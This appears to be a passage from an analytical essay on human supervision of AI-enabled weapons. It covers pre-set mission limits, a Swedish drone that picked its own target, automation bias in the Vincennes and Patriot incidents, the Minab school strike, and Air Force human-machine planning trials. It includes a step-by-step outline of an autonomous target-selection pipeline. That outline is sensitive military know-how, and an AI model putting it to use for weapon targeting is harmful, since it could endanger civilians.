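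Even the highest figure isn't evidence for removing the supervisor. CSIS notes that these systems typically don't find, select and engage targets on their own. Most of the gain comes from steering after a person has chosen the target. A hit rate also counts any hit on the object the pilot marked, whether or not it was a lawful target.

Some Ukrainian developers are wary of letting weapons fire automatically. DevDroid's remotely controlled machine guns detect and track people automatically, but the company has not enabled automatic firing because soldiers on both sides may wear the same uniform. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* quotes a man from the company as saying that it could do so but first needs more feedback from ground forces.

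### Limits set in advance

A supervisor who expects to lose the link can set limits beforehand on what the machine does without it. In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, US Navy officer Tim McGeehan compares this to mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and the constraints and leaves the rest to a subordinate. He argues that this approach works much better than detailed control when the link fails. But he warns that in situations the instructions don't cover, the machine is only as good as its algorithms.

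Checked mission orders can carry four kinds of limit:

- Area: the machine may attack only inside a boundary on the map. This fails if civilians are inside it, or if the machine doesn't know where it is. A jammer that cuts the radio may cut satellite navigation too.
- Time: permission to attack lapses after, say, 20 minutes.
- Target type: the machine may attack only certain things, such as radars that are transmitting. Israel's Harpy has done this since the 1990s. It can find and attack a radar whose position nobody knew at launch.
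- Number of attacks: the machine must stop after one or two, so it can't repeat a mistake indefinitely.

The effects of these limits multiply. In a hypothetical example, a drone searches for artillery in farmland where one tractor appears per two square kilometres each hour. If it searches four square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter one tractor on average. If its software mistakes one tractor in ten for a gun, 100 flights will produce about ten attacks on tractors. Cutting the area to one square kilometre and the time to 15 minutes reduces that to about one, but the guns may then be outside the search area.

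Moving targets make this trade-off worse. A truck travelling at 40 km/h can be 2 km away after three minutes and 13 km away after 20, so the supervisor has to draw a much larger area or accept that the drone will probably find nothing. Limits set in advance suit bridges, parked aircraft and fixed radars far better than vehicles on a busy road.

### A drone that chose its own target

In September 2026 several outlets reported a Swedish test in which a drone selected and bombed a target by itself. The test took place that January on a range at Karlskoga, during an event held by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. The software came from Scaleout, a company that began at Uppsala University. "NATO-backed" means that NATO's innovation accelerator selected Scaleout in 2025 (Uppsala University, *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025), not that NATO ran the test.

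According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), people set the limits of a drone's mission and pressed the start button. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by but didn't intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, emphasises that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

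Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software works, though it names a different airframe and different target vehicles from the press reports:

1. A small vision model looks for vehicles in each camera frame, taking about 30 milliseconds per frame.
2. The software estimates each vehicle's position from its apparent size and averages the estimates, which brought the error down to one or two metres.
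3. A formula scores the vehicles, and the drone pursues whichever scores highest. If a higher-scoring one appears, the drone can switch to it.
4. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
5. When it finds the target again with enough confidence, it steers towards it.

The engineering is impressive, but nobody had chosen the engineering vehicle as a target when they pressed start. By the Pentagon's definitions, that makes the drone an autonomous weapon, and an operator-supervised one as long as the standby pilot could stop it. The fourth step also needs a tight limit, because if a truck drives behind a barn and a similar one comes out, the drone could mistake the second truck for its target.

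Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the screen showed an 89 per cent probability of identification before an automatic release. A model's confidence can differ from its measured accuracy, but if 89 per cent of such identifications were correct, 11 of every 100 such releases would hit something else.

The test provides little evidence about jamming, because InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout. A supervisor could have overseen the drone, although it didn't need one. Scaleout designed the system for about 20 metres per second, so the final kilometre would take about 50 seconds. If a supervisor needs 15 seconds to check a target, as in the earlier veto example, the drone would cover about 300 metres in that time, or it could circle until the check is done.

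British, American and Australian soldiers have tested the same division of labour. They programmed drone swarms that then picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026).

Russia may already have used AI targeting in a city. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that operators sent the drone to a particular place and an onboard AI system did the targeting. Ukrainian investigators drew that conclusion from the wreckage of this and several other attacks, though Ukraine has an interest in the finding. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*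 (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and the debris killed the three people, so it isn't clear whether the software selected a bad target or flew the drone badly.

In both cases, people picked an area and left the final choice within it to software. Both systems used computers from the same Nvidia family. The main difference was that the area contained staged vehicles on a test range in Sweden in one case and people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in the other.

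### Seconds to impact

The case for removing the supervisor is much better in defence, because the attacker sets the deadline. Here is an invented timeline for a ship facing a missile that skims the sea at 300 metres per second:

- 0 seconds: the ship's radar first sees the missile, 24 km away.
- 10 seconds: the radar has a firm track.
- 65 seconds: the ship has its last chance to fire an interceptor.
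- 70 seconds: the interceptor meets the missile 3 km from the ship.
- 80 seconds: the missile hits, if nothing has stopped it.

The crew has 55 seconds to decide. With the same distances and delays, the window changes greatly with the attacker's speed:

| Attacker | Time from first sight to impact | Time to decide | Targets one person can check at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack drone, 50 m/s | 480 seconds | 405 seconds | 27 |
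| Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | 80 seconds | 55 seconds | 3 |
| Supersonic missile, 800 m/s | 30 seconds | 11 seconds | 0 |

A person has time to approve a shot at one subsonic missile. If eight arrive together, the same person can check only three, and the other five may sink the ship. A supersonic missile leaves no time for even one check. Waiting for approval in that case would lose the crew for the sake of a procedure, even though the missile has nobody aboard.

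The argument is weaker when threats are numerous but slow. In the table, a hundred slow drones would overwhelm one supervisor, but four supervisors could check them all in the time available. Adding supervisors doesn't help when a missile arrives too fast for anyone to check it. Even in the supersonic case, though, the captain supervises in advance by deciding when to switch the defence to automatic, which directions it covers, and how fast and low an object must fly before it counts as a missile. Those settings depend on knowing where friendly aircraft are, and the *Gettysburg* shows how dangerous it can be to assume that knowledge.

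Advocates extend the argument to attack, saying that an enemy whose machines don't wait for approval will find and strike first. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* quotes an executive at Shield AI, an American company that sells autonomy software, as saying that its product takes a drone from reconnaissance to strike "at the speed the threat demands".

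That is true of some targets, such as a missile launcher that drives off minutes after firing, but not of a bridge or a fuel depot. Whether the enemy uses supervisors also matters less than it seems, because the defender has the same 55 seconds to respond to an incoming missile whether a person or a machine launched it. An enemy without supervisors gains an advantage only when both sides are racing to do the same thing and a few seconds decide who wins.

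### What else the link is for

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues that the preference for a human on the loop is practical as well as ethical, because the link also has military uses.

The most obvious loss is the ability to call off an attack. In June 2019 President Trump called off air strikes on Iran, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. If machines already sent out can no longer receive orders, their commander can't call them back, whether the reason is a ceasefire, a mistake in the intelligence or a change of mind.

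A working link lets a supervisor save weapons by retargeting them in flight. If ten drones are flying towards ten trucks and artillery destroys four of the trucks, the supervisor can send the four spare drones elsewhere. Without a link, those drones may hit trucks that are already destroyed. A link seems useful even to Shield AI, which sells technology for operating without one, since its own demonstration included in-flight target updates.

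The benefit of controlling escalation is harder to estimate but is probably the most important. McGeehan imagines a military counterpart to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs misread the market and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in value. If two navies' machines each treated the other's warning shot as an attack, they could exchange missiles before either government knew anything had happened. Both governments would want a person to slow things down by taking a minute to ask what is going on.

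Transmissions can still reveal the sender, and good communications still tempt senior commanders to interfere, as earlier navies found. But a craft that only receives can be ordered to stop without revealing itself, provided nobody jams the broadcast.

### Impossible or inconvenient

Human supervision over a live link is impossible less often than advocates of autonomy imply, but there are real cases. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a deep submarine can't send live video. A drone can't use its radio in the last 300 metres before a strong jammer. A supersonic missile leaves no time for a reply, however good the connection.

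In many other cases a link would be possible, but it would require more equipment or people, or carry more risk. A relay aircraft could carry the signal over a hill, though the enemy might shoot it down. A cable could replace the radio if the target is near enough. More supervisors could divide a swarm of slow drones among themselves, and a craft under emission control could send one brief burst before it fires.

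A link too weak for video may also be enough for a decision. A 20-kilobyte photograph takes 16 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, a tiny fraction of the data rate video needs. If someone then takes 15 seconds to look at it, the pirate-hunting craft could have its answer about half a minute after finding the boat. That is a short delay when the boat will still be in view an hour later, and a commander who refuses to accept it should have to explain why.

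## Whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Waiting half a minute for an officer to look at a photograph makes sense only if the officer then rejects the fishing boats and keeps the pirates. Officers can trust the machine too readily and approve its errors, which is called automation bias. They can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting the machine's sound advice in favour of their own judgement.

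Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias can lead to either action or inaction. A person who follows a wrong alert makes an error of commission, while one who does nothing because no alert came makes an error of omission. An approval step can catch errors of commission, but it can't help with a threat that the machine never flagged.

### Why most alarms can be false

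Suppose a ship's software examines 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 95 per cent of the hostile contacts and 5 per cent of the others. That sounds accurate, but it produces about 9.5 true flags and 49.5 false ones, because harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 99 to one. The outcome then depends on the person who reviews the flags:

| What the reviewer does | False flags left | True flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
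|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Rejects 20% of false flags | 39.6 | 9.5 | 19% |
| Rejects 80% of false flags | 9.9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Rejects 80% of false flags and 40% of true ones | 9.9 | 5.7 | 37% |

Rejecting 80 per cent of the false flags instead of 20 per cent spares about 30 harmless contacts, but about half of the contacts the better reviewer approves are still harmless. The reviewer in the last row is just as good at spotting false flags but distrusts the machine so much that he or she lets nearly four real enemies through.

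The same software would look much better in an exercise where 500 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile. It would produce 475 true flags and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its flags would be right. An operator who trained there would learn to trust the flags, but at sea five out of six would be false.

A reliable machine can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

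### The Vincennes: right data, wrong belief

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's investigation, which had the data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

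The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had reported a military code, possibly because his equipment was still set to the range of the airport and picked up another aircraft there. Others called out a falling altitude. Someone suggested it might be a commercial flight, but the aircraft didn't answer radio warnings and kept coming.

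The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat, while he was also directing a gun battle. Fogarty concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part in the incident, as the crew fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. He also wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on his combat system alone.

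Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can cause deaths, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected this output. Fogarty's findings support a weaker version of this claim. Aegis recorded the correct altitude and code but didn't label the aircraft an airliner, and the crew had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" under their standard procedure. The crew seem to have misread the data more than they overruled it. The ship's large screens also didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators under fire had to work that out from changing digits on a small display. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding this information to the large screens.

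### Patriot: wrong data, accepted

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. In both cases the system misidentified the aircraft and its operators accepted the identification.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because it was descending towards the battery on a similar path. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They believed a missile was about to hit them and had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

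The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry traced the error to decisions taken well before that minute:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than Iraq's arsenal required.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider picture.
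- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

The board thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot. The system showed an incoming ballistic missile, and the controllers believed it. A short-range ballistic missile arrives within a few minutes of launch, so they had little time to question the track. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) adds that an officer ordered the launchers readied but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

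A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had planned for. In Iraq, though, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misidentified one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile.

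*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that defaulted to automatic settings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, no direct link to headquarters and a missing reply that seemed to confirm the label. Even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the label against, so psychology alone doesn't explain the mistake. The *Gettysburg*'s crew later misread missing replies in much the same way.

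The two cases also call for opposite corrections. Training operators to trust the computer, based on the *Vincennes* case, would have made a Patriot crew more dangerous.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Accidents can't show how often reviewers are right, because nobody investigates the alarms that an operator correctly ignored. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, the person received advice that the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer to match. The advice was right or wrong at random.

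People who knew least about AI switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This pattern suggests that people with a little knowledge trust AI too readily, although switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting before it makes them more careful, but the survey didn't test this because it compared different people and didn't train anyone.

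People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch to the AI's advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

Results from members of the public may not apply to soldiers. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When only trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

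The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. An army would want its officers to respond as the cadets did, provided that the description is true. If a manufacturer exaggerates its testing, officers who respond this way will accept more errors.

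Kahn and colleagues report similar algorithm aversion in both groups, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people are much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but the numbers don't clearly support this. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The published count is 516. The stated method counts only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but a count this high suggests that it also includes rounds in which the AI agreed. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

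The result on wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets scored 77 per cent in practice and the public 52 per cent, so the cadets probably had more right answers to lose by following bad advice. They still switched to wrong answers less often.

These results don't show that West Point's training caused the difference, because people who choose a military academy may already differ from other students. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They were volunteers earning a little course credit, and half of them finished the survey within about 12 minutes. The experiment didn't test errors of omission, or how an officer's attention changes after 500 correct flags in a row.

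### What helps

Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on civilians doing tasks where a mistake hurts nobody.

Training helps with some errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This fits the Patriot case, where crews had practised recognising threats but also needed practice recognising false alarms. A realistic course would also include long stretches of correct flags followed by a wrong one.

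In the same experiment, adding a second person didn't help. Two-person crews followed wrong automated directions and missed unannounced problems as often as people working alone. This is a problem for armed forces, which tend to add more approvals. In the example above, a reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of false flags leaves 9.9. A second, equally good reviewer who judges independently would cut that to about two. If the second reviewer sees the first approval and defers to it, 9.9 false flags still get through, despite having two approvals.

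Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explaining an AI's recommendation made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation can also be accurate when the recommendation is wrong, as "the contact is fast and isn't answering" would have been in the case of the Tornado.

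Making people think before they see a machine's advice works better than explaining the advice to them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a military unit that buys software based on user satisfaction may choose the wrong one. A compulsory wait is also much more practical for a planned strike than for a missile defence crew with one minute to act.

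Giving supervisors independent evidence is the remedy with the clearest rationale. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Supervisors in the pirate mission can do this by checking the output against photographs. A confidence score of 94 per cent doesn't help them verify the output independently, because the machine produces the score too.

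An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, proposes building these ideas into procedure. It imagines a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an AI has recommended. A second authority would approve the riskier strikes, the operator would read out the model's name, confidence score and data sources, and a legal officer would ask five set questions. The best of these is whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI". Five questions in 90 seconds would leave at most 18 seconds for each. No one has published a trial of these procedures, and Skitka's results with crews are a reason to run one before relying on the second approval.

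### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. There is no final death toll. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including more than 120 children, while Iranian state media put the number at 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

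Investigators' findings so far are narrower than the claim, made by many people, that the attack was an AI error. Some of the findings come from an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published.

- Who did it: a US military investigation reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relays. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.
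- What went wrong: in the same account, US Central Command officers drew up the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. They were attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base that had once included the school building. Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, describes, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.
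- Whether the missile missed: a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact. Amnesty also found that guided weapons had hit it directly.
- Whether it was a crime: the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

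In *UN Report*, published on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) reports that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. But the passages he quotes describe recklessness and a failure to verify the target. The UN mission found that the Americans aimed at the building without properly checking what it had become, but did not find that they knew they were attacking children.

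No published inquiry has established that AI caused the error. The Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets, supported the opening bombardment, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that several news reports, citing American officials, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the claims about warnings and AI remain allegations. Human Rights Watch asked Congress to find out what part, if any, automated systems played.

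The pace of the attack doesn't show how well anyone reviewed the school either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know who looked at the school's file, when, and what was in it.

If the reported cause is right, an approval step could easily have missed the mistake even without automation bias. An officer who checked the coordinates against the intelligence file would have found a match, and software reading the same file would have reached the same answer faster. A recent photograph might have exposed the mistake, because the wall had stood for about ten years. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience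 civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it merely copied existing tasks.

In 2022 the Pentagon began to build a better check, a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They were referring to American operations in general, so this isn't evidence that the programme would have saved the school.

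Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software could improve verification if it compares each target with recent images, maps and lists of schools. If it mainly checks one old database against another, it will increase confidence in the targets without providing new evidence.

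### The approval button

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, spoke at a hearing on military AI held on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio reported her as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation soon enough to stop it.

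The Pentagon's standing answer is Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This addresses only part of Mysyshyn's objection, because the directive governs weapons and she was also talking about software that recommends targets to a person, who then orders an ordinary strike. Even when a weapon's design allows for judgment, people may not have time to exercise it. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, meanwhile, calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around what AI can do.

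Outsiders can rarely tell how much judgement goes into an approval. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli military rejected the magazine's figures as baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. The dispute is hard to resolve without records that outsiders can inspect.

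Review time is a weak measure of control, even when it is recorded reliably, because an officer can look at a wrong label for ten minutes and still approve it. Armed forces could measure control more directly by planting errors. Airport security already does something similar when it projects images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. An evaluator could slip 50 false recommendations and 50 sound ones into a targeting team's exercises, with no real weapons connected, and count how many of each the team rejects. A team that rejects 40 of the false ones and two of the sound ones is exercising control, while one that rejects ten of each is doing no better than random. The planted errors would have to look like ordinary work, because people who expect a test check more carefully.

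## What trials and combat show about mixed teams

A targeting team that rejects planted errors is a working check on the machine, but it might still win fewer battles than the machine would alone. Showing that supervision makes a force more effective requires evidence of results, such as missions completed, ships sunk, or at least plans that would have worked.

A mixed team can outperform people working alone and still do worse than the machine alone. Suppose officers alone produce 60 good plans in 100, software alone produces 90, and officers using the software produce 80. An official could truthfully announce that teaming raised the officers' score by a third, even though the team produced ten fewer good plans than the software alone. To show that the person and the machine each help, a trial must compare the team with people alone and with the machine alone. Reports of military trials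 almost never include both comparisons.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

The best-known recent trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software developers work with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and build tools for one part of the managers' job.

In the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. They fought a simulated scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that the teams' average decision time fell seven-fold. The software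 responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

The seven-fold figure is the only published Air Force result from the 2025 sprints that compares human-machine teams with people working without the software, and it measures only speed. The battle managers always worked without the software first, so some of the gain may come from practice or from an easier second scenario. Practice is unlikely to explain most of a seven-fold change, but the Air Force could have ruled it out by having half the crews start with the software.

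The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes to read one company's solutions to a single problem.

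Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave a more modest account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, not 30 times as many, so the two accounts must be counting different things. Claude also said that some of the machine's plans weren't viable, and gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans.

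That check largely determines how fast the team is. If an officer spends a minute checking each of the ten plans, the team needs just over ten minutes. That is still faster than the 16 minutes people took working alone, but most of the machine's speed advantage is gone. Software that ranked its plans well and showed the officer only the best three would help more than software that produced another 300.

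In the third sprint, in September 2025, the tools planned whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with the tankers, jamming and reconnaissance it would need. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the project's director says that the best machine's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable.

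This compares the best machine with typical officers, which favours the machine. A fair comparison would use the average machine or the best officers. If the tools built by the seven teams were equally good, with 90 per cent of their plans viable, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 97 per cent through luck alone. But luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48 per cent, so at least one tool probably did plan better than the officers on this task.

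The task may also have suited the software. The problems included space, cyber and electronic warfare, which are outside most air battle managers' usual work. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). One officer described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. That suggests officers working with the software might do better than either alone, but Henley gives no viability score for such teams.

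The Air Force then began combining the tools. In a May 2026 experiment, software identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and generated courses of action. A captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The Air Force was still analysing the data.

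Joining tools together also compounds their errors. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and each depends on the one before, the chain is right about 73 per cent of the time. A person who caught and corrected half the errors at each step would raise that to about 86 per cent. This is a good argument for supervision, and the Air Force could easily test it by running the chain with and without the person. So far it has published mostly findings on speed and workload. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), which describes the most recent sprint, gives no accuracy figures.

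None of these plans was tested against an enemy. Judges called a plan viable if they thought it would work, but a real opponent would move, hide or attack first.

### When a team beats its better half

Civilian researchers have made the missing comparison many times. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every one of them measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

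g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The effect size g gives the difference between average scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. A positive g means the team did better. The teams scored +0.64 against people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. The teams scored −0.23 against whichever was better, the people or the AI, so on average the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

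The average conceals a large difference:

| Experiments | Team against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 69 per cent, below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

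This is a problem for the usual argument for supervision. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an officer approves a strike. In the third DASH sprint, the best machine planned far better than the typical officer. If the same pattern held there, giving officers the final say would make the machine's plans worse.

Results from experiments on people working with AI may not apply to military supervisors. An officer may know something the software doesn't, such as the weather over the target, whereas experimenters often show people and AI the same picture or text. Most of the experiments also had nothing to do with war, and many used people recruited online. Still, anyone who expects military supervisors to do better than the people in these experiments should have to provide evidence.

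The loss from combining people and AI persists with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who also carried out the 2024 analysis, report in *AutoAnalysis* that mixed teams scored +0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The result covers 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

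AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain unnoticed errors. The −0.35 figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of these civilian experiments, like the Air Force's, never tested the AI alone.

In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This resembles a well-designed military team, where software searches the sea and a person decides whether a boat is hostile, more than it resembles an officer checking a finished recommendation. The finding is a correlation, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance.

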